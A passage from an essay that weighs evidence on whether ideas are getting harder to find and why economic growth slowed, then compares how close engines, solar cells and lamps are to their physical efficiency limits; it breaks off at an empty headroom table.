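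The economist Tyler Cowen popularised the most familiar explanation in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). In his account, the American economy had long relied on low-hanging fruit such as free land, talented children who had not yet had much schooling, and the major technologies of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Growth slowed once people had used these up. *Draft for comment* notes that Cowen considers this phase temporary, and his book's subtitle says that America will eventually feel better. New fields can provide more easy gains.

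Robert Gordon is more pessimistic, because he thinks some of the largest gains can happen only once, such as electrifying a country's homes, bringing in running water or moving most of its people from farms to cities. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner in about a century and has not become faster since the late 1950s. Radio signals already travel at the speed of light, so no later invention can deliver a short message noticeably sooner. Later inventions can still carry far more data more cheaply, but Gordon claims that such improvements matter less than the original step did.

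Benjamin Jones (not Bloom's co-author Charles Jones) proposed a third mechanism in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Researchers have to learn existing knowledge before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn. They can study for longer, which shortens their working lives, or specialise more narrowly, which requires larger teams. Jones found both responses among American inventors, whose age at first invention rose by a little over half a year per decade and whose teams grew. A separate study he did of Nobel laureates and great inventors found that the typical age at which they did their most important work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. He used a model to connect these trends to slower growth but did not test the connection against data on output.

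The three mechanisms differ in what could undo them. A new field would restore Cowen's low-hanging fruit, at least for a while, but a one-time gain such as the electrification of homes can't be repeated. The burden of knowledge comes from how humans learn, so it would be smaller for a researcher who could absorb a whole literature in a day. Of the three, it gives the least reason to expect AI to run into the same trouble. Bloom and colleagues' ratio falls in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

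### Evidence from science

Cowen and Ben Southwood surveyed the wider evidence in *Is the Rate of Scientific Progress Slowing Down?* (2019), including productivity growth, patents, crop yields, life expectancy and Moore's law, and concluded that progress had slowed. They regard the measures as partly independent. But several are the same ones that Bloom and colleagues use, and output growth, output per worker and TFP are defined in ways that make them almost certain to move together. The survey therefore provides fewer separate pieces of evidence than its list suggests, though it is broader than any single study.

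Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen used a survey rather than economic statistics in *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018). They asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and pick the more important one. Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s highest. Ratings in chemistry and medicine stayed about level or rose slightly. Because the number of scientists and their spending had grown many times over, Collison and Nielsen concluded that science had become much less efficient per person and per dollar. But the Nobel committees award about the same number of prizes every year, so this method could not have detected an increase in the number of important discoveries.

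Other researchers count innovations directly. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took some 7,200 events from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided them by world population. He reported that innovations per person peaked in 1873 and had since fallen to about the level of 1600.

Critics objected that such lists undercount recent work because it takes time to see what was important. In 2005, the year of Huebner's article, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published the discovery that later made mRNA vaccines possible, and hardly anyone noticed. This objection is a good reason to ignore the last few decades of the curve, but a weaker reason to doubt a peak in 1873, since historians have had ample time to recognise the inventions of 1920. Dividing by world population is a bigger problem for the earlier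 part of the curve. Population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so a constant number of innovations a year would mean a fall of over three quarters per person, and most of the additional people never had the chance to do research.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They wanted to know whether new work replaces what came before it or merely builds on it, and they used citations to find out. If later papers cite a study without citing the older works on its reference list, the study has presumably made those works less necessary. If later papers cite both, it has consolidated them. The index is

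CD = (papers citing only the study − papers citing both) ÷ all papers citing the study or its references

and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose ten later papers cite a study or something on its reference list. Six of them cite only the study, two cite both and two cite only the older works. The index is then (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

The average disruption index for papers fell by more than 90 percent from 1945 to 2010 in every broad field, and the average for patents fell nearly as sharply from 1980 to 2010. Yet the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, and the average fell because researchers published far more of everything else. Even at face value, the finding means only that disruptive work has become a smaller share of science.

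The measured decline in disruptiveness is now in doubt. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) attributes most of it to papers for which the database contains no references. A paper scores higher when later papers cite it without citing its references, so a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score of 1 from a single citation. These papers are much more common in the early decades, often because the database is incomplete. Funk, Park and Leahey replied that they still find a decline after removing these papers.

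The index has two further problems. Reference lists have grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite something on the list and so lowers the index even if science has not changed. The patent data also begin in 1976, so early patents appear to have few references. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder (2024) added the missing older citations and found that most of the decline in disruptive patents disappeared. Citation data therefore provide little support for premise 3 at present. The case for that premise depends on Bloom and colleagues, who measure progress without citations.

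### Whether the ratio measures what it should

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the article, accepts that research has become harder by Bloom and colleagues' measure but asks why that measure should be the benchmark. By that measure, a researcher who always adds the same absolute amount seems less productive as the total grows.

Whether chip researchers have become less productive depends on whether progress is measured in percentage or absolute terms. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as many transistors as one in 1971. The choice of measure matters much less for the whole economy. TFP roughly tripled over the period, and the absolute gain per researcher still fell more than tenfold. The figures for new drugs do not involve percentages. The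 dispute about a growth explosion is about percentage growth, so Bloom and colleagues chose the relevant benchmark for it.

Another possibility is that ideas are as easy to find as ever but the people looking for them have become less able on average. If the most gifted people go into research first, each expansion draws in weaker ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) show how this can lower average research productivity, but expect the effect to be temporary because it occurs only while the share of workers in research is rising. Falling average ability probably explains part of the fall in productivity, but it can hardly explain all of it. In the chip example, 100 researchers achieved a doubling in two years, and later it took 1,800 to do the same. If ideas had been equally easy to find, the additional 1,700 people would have contributed nothing, and the industry would have paid them for decades for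 no benefit.

Duplication could explain more of the fall in research productivity. When many teams pursue the same problem, several may find the same answer, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. Suppose research output rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times as many people find twice as much. An 18-fold increase in staff then raises useful effort about 4.2-fold, and the remaining fall in research productivity is also 4.2-fold, which is still large. Duplication is also a form of diminishing returns, since further researchers add less than earlier ones did, but it comes from how many people work at once, not from how much they have already discovered.

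The measurements are open to question. Chip researchers have also worked on power consumption and reliability, which a count of transistors doesn't capture. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with the TFP of the semiconductor industry, which should include at least some of these gains, and research productivity still fell by 5.6 percent a year. National TFP also rises and falls for many reasons other than research. American firms use ideas from abroad, where research has expanded faster in recent decades, so counting foreign researchers would make the fall in research productivity steeper.

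### Firms that still find ideas

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed challenge to Bloom and colleagues in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which covers almost every private employer in the United States. They object that Bloom and colleagues relate research directly to growth, which assumes that ideas and growth move one for one. If growth then disappoints, research appears less productive, even when researchers found as many ideas as before and something else kept those ideas from raising output. Fort and colleagues study the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. They use patents as their measure of ideas and match them to confidential Census records from 1977 onwards.

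By the 2010s, firms were obtaining about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar as in the late 1970s. Because patents vary widely in value, Fort and colleagues also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both rose relative to R&D spending, although breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell sharply before starting to recover.

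Among publicly traded firms, by contrast, patents per R&D dollar fell. Many earlier studies covered only these firms or manufacturers, and both groups have become less representative. Publicly traded firms' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 percent over the period, and manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73 to 12 percent as software and service firms took their place.

Fort and colleagues also estimated how many more patents a firm obtains when it raises its R&D spending. In the late 1970s, a 10 percent increase went with about 2.5 percent more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.6 percent more. So if anything, an additional dollar of R&D has become more effective. But even the later figure implies diminishing returns within a firm, since a firm that doubled its R&D would obtain only about 40 percent more patents.

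They also checked whether firms patent less than would be expected from their R&D, which would suggest that invention had become harder for everyone. They found a clear decline in only 2 of 18 versions of this test. One of the two is the most conventional version, which compares granted patents with R&D spending. In that version, patenting grew much more slowly than expected from spending.

The last step is turning ideas into growth. Firms whose patent holdings grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was at least as strong in recent years as in earlier ones. Growth unrelated to a firm's own patents declined, and after about 2002, factors common to all firms held growth down. If Fort and colleagues are right, the problem is in the wider economy rather than in firms' research.

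Other work supports this view. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the effect of R&D on productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. An unrepresentative focus on manufacturing therefore can't fully explain why earlier studies found a decline. The paper suggests that new ideas now make competitors' technology obsolete more quickly, so each firm gains from its research, but the gains do not last. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* also attributes the problem to the market, and suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

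### How far the two findings conflict

Bloom and colleagues define "research productivity" as a technology's growth rate divided by research effort, while Fort and colleagues define it as the number of new ideas divided by research effort. Suppose an economy has 1,000 patents and a million dollars of R&D yields one more, an increase of 0.1 percent. Later it has 3,000 patents, and a million dollars yields 1.5 more, an increase of 0.05 percent. Research productivity has risen by half under Fort and colleagues' definition but fallen by half under Bloom and colleagues' definition.

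Something like this probably happened. Over the period Fort and colleagues studied, R&D spending rose 2.9-fold and patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, so firms would have obtained more than four times as many patents a year. The total stock of patents must have grown by much more than the 50% rise in patents per dollar. Each dollar therefore bought more patents but increased the stock by a smaller percentage, and a constant growth rate depends on that percentage.

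The formula that both groups discuss makes the point precisely. If A is the stock of ideas and H the number of researchers, then

new ideas per year = δ × H × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant and β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, which the economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990, each researcher finds more ideas as the stock grows, just enough to keep percentage growth constant. With β between 0 and 1, each researcher still finds more ideas than before, but percentage growth per researcher falls. Only when β is above 1 does a researcher find fewer ideas in absolute terms. Fort and colleagues' first result is evidence against a β above 1, but not against one between 0 and 1.

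Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. The estimate for chips is compatible with what Fort and colleagues found, but the estimate for the whole economy is compatible only if the thousandth patent adds much less to TFP than the first did. Fort and colleagues also rightly object that a formula with a separate β for each industry and period can fit any data. If part of the fall in TFP growth has other causes, the value of 3.1 may not describe research at all.

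However, their study does not rule out less productive research as a cause of slower growth. Patents cover only some ideas, and the ideas that firms keep secret or can't patent may have become scarcer. The study measures sales, not physical output, so a firm that uses a patent to charge higher prices or take customers from a rival seems more productive even though the economy has gained little. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now learn less from one another's ideas, and growth theory depends heavily on such spillovers. If the typical patent has become a narrower improvement that is useful only to its owner, one could reasonably say that the valuable kind of idea has become harder to find.

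### Research effort and the slowdown

None of the challenges refutes the observation that percentage growth has required more and more research effort. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts this but adds that people also get better at finding ideas, through more efficient methods and greater total effort, and that the growth rate depends on the balance between the two. Growth has sped up over the long run of history, so on this account the improvement in finding ideas has usually outweighed the increase in difficulty. Harder ideas do not by themselves rule out acceleration, which also depends on how fast research effort can grow.

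Falling research productivity can't explain on its own why TFP growth dropped in the 1970s, because growth also depends on research effort. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research productivity fell 41-fold and effort rose 23-fold, so TFP growth fell by a little under half. If effort had risen 41-fold, growth would not have slowed. Research productivity was already falling in the middle of the century, but TFP still grew by about 2 percent a year because the number of researchers rose quickly enough to make up for it.

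## Other explanations for the slowdown

Growth can slow even if technology is no harder to improve than before. The workforce may grow more slowly, for example, or good methods may take longer to spread from one firm to another. Diminishing returns can explain at most the part of the slowdown that remains after subtracting causes like these.

### Population growth

Slower population growth accounts for part of the fall in world output growth. World population growth peaked at an average of 2.1 percent a year between 1965 and 1970, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Number of people reaching age 100 years never greater than it is today*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2019* gives 1.1 percent for 2019.

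Suppose that world output grew by 5.4 percent a year in the 1960s and 3.0 percent in the 2010s, while population grew by 2.0 and then 1.2 percent. Output per person then grew by 3.3 percent a year in the 1960s (1.054/1.020) and 1.8 percent in the 2010s (1.030/1.012). Total growth fell by 2.4 percentage points but growth per person fell by only about 1.5, so measuring growth per person removes more than a third of the slowdown. If output instead grew by 5.0 percent a year in the 1960s, it removes about two fifths.

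Vinding's figures for total output therefore overstate the fall that technology has to explain. Slower population growth may also explain part of the fall in growth per person, because it leaves an economy with a larger share of older firms. Using a model of firms, Inokuma and Sánchez (2023) estimate in *From Population Growth to TFP Growth* that this effect has reduced US TFP growth by 0.3 percentage points since 1970.

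### Jones's account of American growth

In the theory of Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, population also matters because people produce ideas. A million people can use an idea as easily as one person can, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people look for them. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones uses this theory to divide the growth in US output per person since the 1950s, which averaged about 2 percent a year, among its sources.

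| Source of growth | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade during the twentieth century, and an extra year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent, so schooling added about half a percent a year. The share of people in work rose from around 55 to 62 percent as more women took jobs. Talent was better allocated because employers discriminated less against women and Black Americans, and Jones takes the figure of 0.3 for this effect from a study of 1960 to 2010.

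That leaves 1.0 point for new ideas. Jones assumes the stock of ideas grows a third as fast as the number of researchers. The labour force grew by about 1 percent a year, which accounts for 0.3 points, and he assigns the other 0.7 to the rising share of workers who do research. This split is uncertain. If ideas grew half as fast as the number of researchers, each source would contribute 0.5 points. Fernald and Jones used the same method in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) and calculated a ratio of 0.38 from data on research employment, which is close to a third.

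In this account, only population growth can keep raising incomes indefinitely. Years of schooling are limited by lifespan, the share of workers doing research can't exceed 100 percent, and moving people between jobs can't raise incomes further once everyone has the job in which they are most productive. If these other sources of growth ran out while the population kept growing by 1 percent a year, income per person would grow by 0.3 percent a year. At that rate, income per person would take about 230 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

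Even that may be too optimistic. According to the United Nations, over half the world's population already lived in countries with fewer than 2.1 births per woman in 2019. Jones finds that if the number of researchers shrinks steadily, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling and living standards stop rising.

### Fewer researchers or fewer ideas

Jones's model assumes that ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded, so it is only a partial alternative to diminishing returns. But in the model, each doubling of the number of researchers eventually raises the stock of ideas by the same percentage. With a ratio of one third, the increase is 26 percent, whether the number goes from one million to two million or from ten million to twenty million. If ideas were running out, the second doubling would raise the stock by a smaller percentage than the first. In Jones's account, growth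 slows when research effort grows more slowly, and it would recover if research effort grew faster again.

One test of this is whether research growth slowed before productivity growth did. Jones reports that US research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. TFP growth slowed at about the same time.

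With a ratio of one third, the 1.3-point decline in US research growth would eventually lower growth by about 0.4 points. But if ideas get harder to find as quickly as the data for the whole economy suggest, Jones calculates that growth would take roughly 7 to 14 years to move halfway to its new rate. A change in 2003 can therefore explain only part of a slowdown that began around 2004. Adding China and Russia also removes most of the decline in research growth, though it is unclear how much Chinese research advanced the frontier. The figures start in 1981, so they don't cover the larger fall in the 1970s.

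### Schooling, ageing and Gordon's headwinds

Schooling has stopped adding much to American growth. Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in education and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later generations have not spent longer. Robert Gordon counts this among the "headwinds" that hold growth back in addition to weaker inventions. The others he stresses are an ageing population, rising inequality and government debt. Inequality and debt mainly affect how much income most households can keep, so schooling and ageing are the alternatives to diminishing returns as explanations for slower growth in output.

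The economist Dietrich Vollrath, in *Fully Grown*, gives schooling and ageing the largest role. US output per person grew by 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century and by 1.00 percent in the first two decades of the twenty-first. Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, an essay on the book, lists Vollrath's breakdown of the difference of 1.25 points:

- 0.80 from slower growth in human capital
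- 0.20 from the shift of spending to services
- 0.15 from less turnover of firms and workers
- 0.10 from people moving less between regions

Human capital here covers workers' schooling, age, hours and number relative to the population. The last of these fell the most, because baby boomers had fewer children than their parents did and then began to retire. Vollrath regards the slowdown as a sign of success, since people chose smaller families as living standards rose and women gained access to education and careers.

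A reviewer in the Australian magazine Inside Story objects that part of the slowdown was not a success. Between 2000 and 2020, the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 in the workforce fell by more than four percentage points. Without that fall, the workforce would have been 5 percent larger, which is equivalent to about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. This is a fair criticism of Vollrath's optimism, but the smaller workforce is also a cause of slower growth that has little to do with the difficulty of invention.

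Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022), in *Why is productivity slowing down?*, find that changes in the composition of the workforce explain none of the US slowdown after 2005. This seems to contradict Vollrath, but they study output per hour, while Vollrath studies output per person. When people retire or work shorter hours, output per person falls, but output per hour doesn't have to. This difference also helps separate ageing from diminishing returns, because only diminishing returns should lower output per hour and TFP directly. Growth in both slowed after 2004, so ageing can't be the whole explanation.

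Schooling affects output per hour, but the rise in schooling had already slowed before 2005. In the data Goldin and colleagues use, changes in the workforce's age, sex and education contributed 0.16 percentage points a year to growth before 2005 and 0.17 afterwards. Schooling therefore helps explain why growth is slower than in the mid-twentieth century, but not why it fell again after 2004.

### The shift to services

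Productivity is often harder to raise in services than in goods production. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Vollrath gives the example of a restaurant that tries to run with half its staff. Diners would notice, but someone buying a laptop can't tell how many people it took to make it. As goods became cheaper, people spent a growing share of their income on services such as education and health care.

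A shift in spending from goods to services can lower average productivity growth even if no industry slows down. Suppose productivity rises by 3 percent a year in goods and 1 percent in services. An economy that spends 60 percent of its income on goods and the rest on services has productivity growth of 2.2 percent. If the share spent on goods falls to 40 percent, growth falls to 1.8 percent.

Long-run estimates agree fairly well. In the LSE article, Vollrath says the shift has taken 0.2 to 0.25 percentage points off annual growth since the middle of the twentieth century. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2012) calculated that US productivity would have grown 0.2 to 0.3 points a year faster between 1947 and 2010 if the mix of industries had not changed. However, the process is gradual, and Goldin and colleagues find that it explains almost none of the sudden slowdown after 2005. Shifts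 between industries reduced US growth by 0.16 points a year before 2005 and by 0.19 afterwards.

Growth has slowed within industries, which diminishing returns could explain but a change in the mix of industries alone could not. Slower growth within manufacturing accounts for almost half of the US slowdown after 2005, and slower growth within wholesale and retail trade for about another quarter. The Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* similarly finds Vollrath less convincing on why growth within many industries is so slow. More than a third of American output now comes from sectors whose productivity has declined since 2000.

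The shift to services is compatible with rapid invention, but it gives little reason to expect a growth explosion. According to strategy+business' *The upside of slow growth*, Vollrath doubts that self-driving cars and 3D printing will transform growth, partly because producing goods more efficiently would move even more spending to services. Technology that did the service work itself would have a different effect, if customers accepted it.

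### Competition and the spread of new methods

Goldin and colleagues try to estimate how much each cause contributed to the slowdown after 2005. They look for causes that are large enough, began before the slowdown and apply to many countries, since almost all rich economies slowed at about the same time. In the United States, growth in output per hour fell from 2.6 to 1.0 percent a year, and they divide the fall among these causes as follows.

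| Cause | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| Slower growth of capital per hour | 0.70 |
| Smaller gains from better allocation among firms | 0.38 |
| Smaller spillovers from software, research and other intangible capital | 0.28 |
| Errors in measurement | 0.21 |
| Slower growth of trade | 0.13 |
| Composition of the workforce | −0.01 |

These add up to 1.7 points, slightly more than the whole fall, without counting any effect from weaker innovation. But the close match is partly luck. Goldin and colleagues estimate that these causes could plausibly explain anywhere from 15 to 195 percent of the slowdown, and they warn that the causes overlap. For Japan, their method implies a 1.2-point fall in TFP growth that does not appear in the same data, while for France it explains only about half of the slowdown in output per hour.

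The largest item, the slower growth of capital, could be partly a result of slower invention, because firms invest less when they have fewer new technologies worth investing in. Goldin and colleagues attribute half of the slowdown in capital growth to the financial crisis and half to longer-term trends such as globalisation, but the equal split is a rough guess.

Weaker competition could slow growth by changing how business is allocated among firms. If established firms can keep rivals out, efficient firms may take fewer customers from inefficient ones. The estimate of 0.38 is the average of three figures (0.06, 0.41 and 0.66) that depend on how economists calculate markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs. Economists also disagree about what rising markups mean, since a large firm may have high markups because it faces few rivals or because its costs are unusually low. In the LSE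 article, Vollrath argues that higher markups did not lower growth, because activity moved to industries that make more valuable products.

Knowledge may also spread from leading firms to the rest more slowly than it used to. Goldin and colleagues describe a model by the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates in which this slower spread explains recent trends among American firms better than taxes, research subsidies or the cost of starting a firm. Akcigit and Ates suggest that leading firms use patents to block competitors, and they document a sharp rise in the share of patents that the top 1 percent of innovating firms create or buy.

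If slower diffusion is the main cause of the slowdown, leading firms should keep improving at their old pace while others fall behind. If invention has become harder, the leaders should slow down too. The productivity gap between leaders and other firms has widened, which fits slower diffusion. But the gap can widen even if both groups slow down, so growth in the leaders' physical output per worker would be better evidence.

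New methods can also spread slowly because firms need time to reorganise. Electric motors replaced steam power in factories only about four decades after the first major inventions, and the large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories. Computers might follow the same pattern. But more firms entered and left the market during earlier transitions, while in recent decades fewer have done so in the United States. This is some evidence against the idea that the gains from computers are merely delayed.

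### Regulation of building and energy

Regulation could slow growth by preventing people from using technology they already have. Limits on housing construction, for example, raise rents in productive cities and may keep out workers who would earn more there. Vollrath attributes 0.10 points of the US slowdown to people moving less, and housing rules can explain only part of that. Clancy notes that people may dislike moving, in which case the high mobility of the late twentieth century was the exception.

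Permits can similarly delay power plants and transmission lines, so companies build few of them even when engineers have better designs. But most of the older research on energy and productivity concerns prices. One explanation for the slowdown of 1973 to 1979 is that firms adapted their equipment to expensive energy in ways that made it less productive. Another is that they ran machines that used a lot of energy less often and scrapped them sooner. High energy prices fit the timing of the slowdown's start but not its length, because US productivity growth stayed low for another decade after oil became much cheaper in the mid-1980s.

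In the LSE article, Vollrath rejects regulation as a cause because states and industries with more regulation have, if anything, grown faster. This counts against a large effect but doesn't rule one out, since governments may add rules where an industry is expanding quickly. A better test would compare the cost of the same technology under different rules. If a reactor of a given design becomes cheaper with experience where permits are quick, and more expensive where they are slow, the rules are probably the cause. If it becomes no cheaper anywhere, the cause is more likely to be the technology itself. The slowdown also affected almost all rich countries, so national rules are unlikely to be the main cause unless many countries tightened theirs at the same time.

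### What remains for diminishing returns

In Gordon's figures, US TFP growth fell by 1.5 percentage points between 1920–1970 and 2004–2014. Ageing and shorter hours explain little of this, because TFP already accounts for changes in labour. The shift to services explains perhaps 0.2 points, the growing share of older firms 0.3 points, and smaller gains from allocation 0.4 points, which leaves 0.6 points unexplained. But the effects of older firms and poor allocation partly overlap, and if the overlap is complete, 0.9 points remain unexplained.

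That leaves between two fifths and three fifths of the fall for diminishing returns, regulation and slower growth in research together. The range is rough because the estimates come from different periods and methods. Diminishing returns may still be the largest single cause of the fall in US TFP growth. They probably explain a much smaller part of the fall in the growth of total world output, where slower population growth alone accounts for more than a third.

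AI would help most with a shortage of researchers. Jones notes that the world has fewer than 10 million researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. Even without AI, that number could grow much larger. Jones calculates that if economic development multiplied it by three to seven, incomes would eventually be 44 to 91 percent higher, which could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over a century. Women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face might raise growth in the United States by up to another 0.3 points.

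Machines that could do research might increase the supply of research effort much faster than schools can. But if ideas grow a third as fast as research effort, sustaining explosive growth of 30 percent a year in output per person would require about 2.2 times as much research effort each year as the year before, since 1.3 cubed is about 2.2.

AI could also make up for a shrinking workforce by doing the work of people who retire, and it could make skills available without years of schooling. It would do less about building permits or weak competition. If leading firms adopt AI much earlier than others, the gap between them could widen further.

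## How close machines are to the limits of energy efficiency

Physical limits mean that some returns to invention must diminish. A motor can't deliver more energy than it takes in, so once it turns 90 percent of its electricity into motion, no later design can be more than a ninth more efficient. A more intelligent designer, human or machine, would face the same limit. Vinding relies on this when he argues that better minds would still have to work with machines that have little room to improve.

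An efficiency limit is the highest ratio of useful output to energy input that physics allows for a given task. Headroom is the number of times an efficiency could still double before it reaches that limit:

headroom = log2(limit ÷ present efficiency)

A machine at 25 percent of its efficiency limit has two doublings of efficiency left, a machine at 50 percent has one, and a machine at 90 percent has 0.15.

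### What sets the limit

Conservation of energy sets the efficiency limit for a machine that turns electricity into motion. A motor that receives 100 joules of electricity can deliver at most 100 joules of motion. It delivers somewhat less because its copper wires resist the current, its iron core heats up as the magnetic field changes, and its bearings rub.

Engines that run on heat face a stricter limit, which the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. It has to pass some on because total entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out, can't fall. Heat carries entropy equal to its amount divided by its absolute temperature, which engineers measure in kelvins from absolute zero. An engine that takes in 100 joules at 1,500 kelvins must therefore pass on at least 20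 joules at 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, because 100/1,500 equals 20/300. That leaves at most 80 joules of work. In general,

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

A heat pump is a heat engine in reverse. It uses work to move heat from a cold place to a warm one, and it can deliver several times as much heat as the electricity it uses, because most of the heat comes from outside. Engineers call the ratio of heat delivered to electricity used the coefficient of performance. Its upper limit is the warm temperature in kelvins divided by the difference between the two temperatures. For a room at 20°C (293 kelvins), the limit is about 29 when the air outside is at 10°C and about 15 when it is at 0°C.

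William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of simple solar cells in 1961. In such a cell, a particle of light (a photon) can free an electron only if it carries a minimum energy, the band gap of the material. A photon with more energy still frees only one electron, and the surplus is lost as heat. Silicon has a band gap of 1.1 electronvolts, so a blue photon of 2.75 electronvolts yields at most 40 percent of its energy. A material with a wider band gap would waste less of the energy in blue light but absorb less red light. The cell also loses some energy by emitting light, because anything that absorbs light also radiates it. With the best band gap, a cell can convert at most about 33 percent of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity.

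This limit assumes a single material that yields one electron per photon. *Enhanced energy conversion efficiencies of solar cells by multiple carrier excitation* gives a limit, under sunlight concentrated 1,000 times, of 38 percent for an ordinary cell and 58 percent for one that frees up to eight electrons per photon. Engineers can also stack materials with different band gaps. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reported an efficiency of 34.85 percent for a stack of two, above the limit for simple cells in unconcentrated sunlight. Wikipedia's *Thermodynamic efficiency limit* gives a maximum of about 86 percent for any solar device.

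### From Newcomen's engine to the combined-cycle plant

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of English mines from 1712. Mine owners later kept records of how much water their engines lifted per bushel of coal, which makes it possible to estimate the efficiency of early engines.

| Engine | Date | Share of fuel energy turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine | 1712 | 0.5% |
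| John Smeaton's improved version | 1770s | 1% |
| James Watt's engine | 1780s | 2–3% |
| Best Cornish engines | 1830s | about 10% |
| Best steam power stations | around 1960 | about 40% |
| Best combined-cycle gas plants | 2020s | about 64% |

Newcomen's engine sprayed cold water into the cylinder to condense the steam, so each stroke wasted much of its steam reheating the metal. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. Cornish engines used steam at higher pressure and let it expand further. In a combined-cycle plant, a gas turbine burns the fuel and its hot exhaust boils water for a steam turbine. If each turbine converts 40 percent of the energy that reaches it, the plant converts 40 percent plus 40 percent of the remaining 60, or 64 percent.

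The efficiency of heat engines has doubled seven times since 1712, but less than half a doubling remains before they reach the Carnot limit, which is about 84 percent at the roughly 1,600°C of the hottest gas turbines. Each doubling also saves less fuel than the one before. Newcomen's engine burned 200 units of fuel energy for each unit of work, and Smeaton cut that to 100. Raising efficiency from 40 to 64 percent saved only about 0.9 units, and a perfect engine at 1,600°C would save less than 0.4 more.

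Engine efficiency doubled once between 1712 and the 1770s and more than three times between then and the 1830s. The next two doublings took about 125 years, and power plants have achieved only two thirds of a doubling since 1960. Yet the world economy grew fastest in the middle of the twentieth century, after more than a hundred years of slower gains in engine efficiency. A slowdown in one maturing technology is therefore weak evidence about the whole economy if other technologies are still young.

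The history also shows that a limit can apply to a particular design rather than to the task itself. Newcomen's boiler produced steam at about 100°C, for which the Carnot limit is only 20 percent. Later engineers exceeded 20 percent by using hotter steam. The Carnot limit does not apply to fuel cells, because they turn chemical energy into electricity without burning the fuel. *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency* (Cullen 2009) points out that this avoids part of the loss in combustion. But fuel cells still can't exceed the energy available in the fuel, so they could be less than twice as efficient as the best gas plants.

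### From candles to LEDs

Lighting engineers measure efficiency in lumens per watt. Lumens measure how bright light looks to the eye. A candle gives roughly 0.2 lumens per watt. An incandescent bulb gives about 14 and a compact fluorescent lamp 50 to 60, according to *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), a post on physicist Tom Murphy's blog, Do the Math. The best LED bulbs on sale now give about 210, ten doublings above the candle.

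Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, draws a trend line through this history. The line rises tenfold per century, or 2.3 percent a year, and reaches the theoretical limit before 2100. He warns that a long series of better lamps can give the false impression that such improvements could continue indefinitely.

The limit for lighting depends on what counts as white light. Murphy's blog gives 251 lumens per watt for a lamp that copies daylight within the visible range and emits nothing outside it. A lamp can do better by leaving out the deep red and violet light that the eye barely sees. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* (Paoli and Cullen, 2019) allows for this and for unavoidable losses in the bulb, and estimates a limit of 284 to 350 lumens per watt. By that estimate, the best bulbs have 0.4 to 0.7 doublings left.

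Murphy estimated in 2022 that LEDs were a factor of three below the efficiency limit. That was fair for ordinary bulbs, but the best ones were already much closer. In Paoli and Cullen's data, the best available bulbs gave 107 lumens per watt in 2015. By 2021 Philips was selling bulbs that gave about 210, nearly double in six years and a far faster improvement than Murphy's trend line shows.

Vinding argues that growth should slow gradually, well before a technology reaches its limit. Steam engines fit this pattern, but LEDs improved very quickly until they had little room left to improve. So the speed of a technology's recent progress doesn't show how close it is to its limit.

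### Headroom by technology

The table compares the current efficiency of a range of technologies with the limit for each. Where a figure is for the best device, most devices in use are less efficient and have more room to improve.

| Technology | Present efficiency | Limit | Headroom in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
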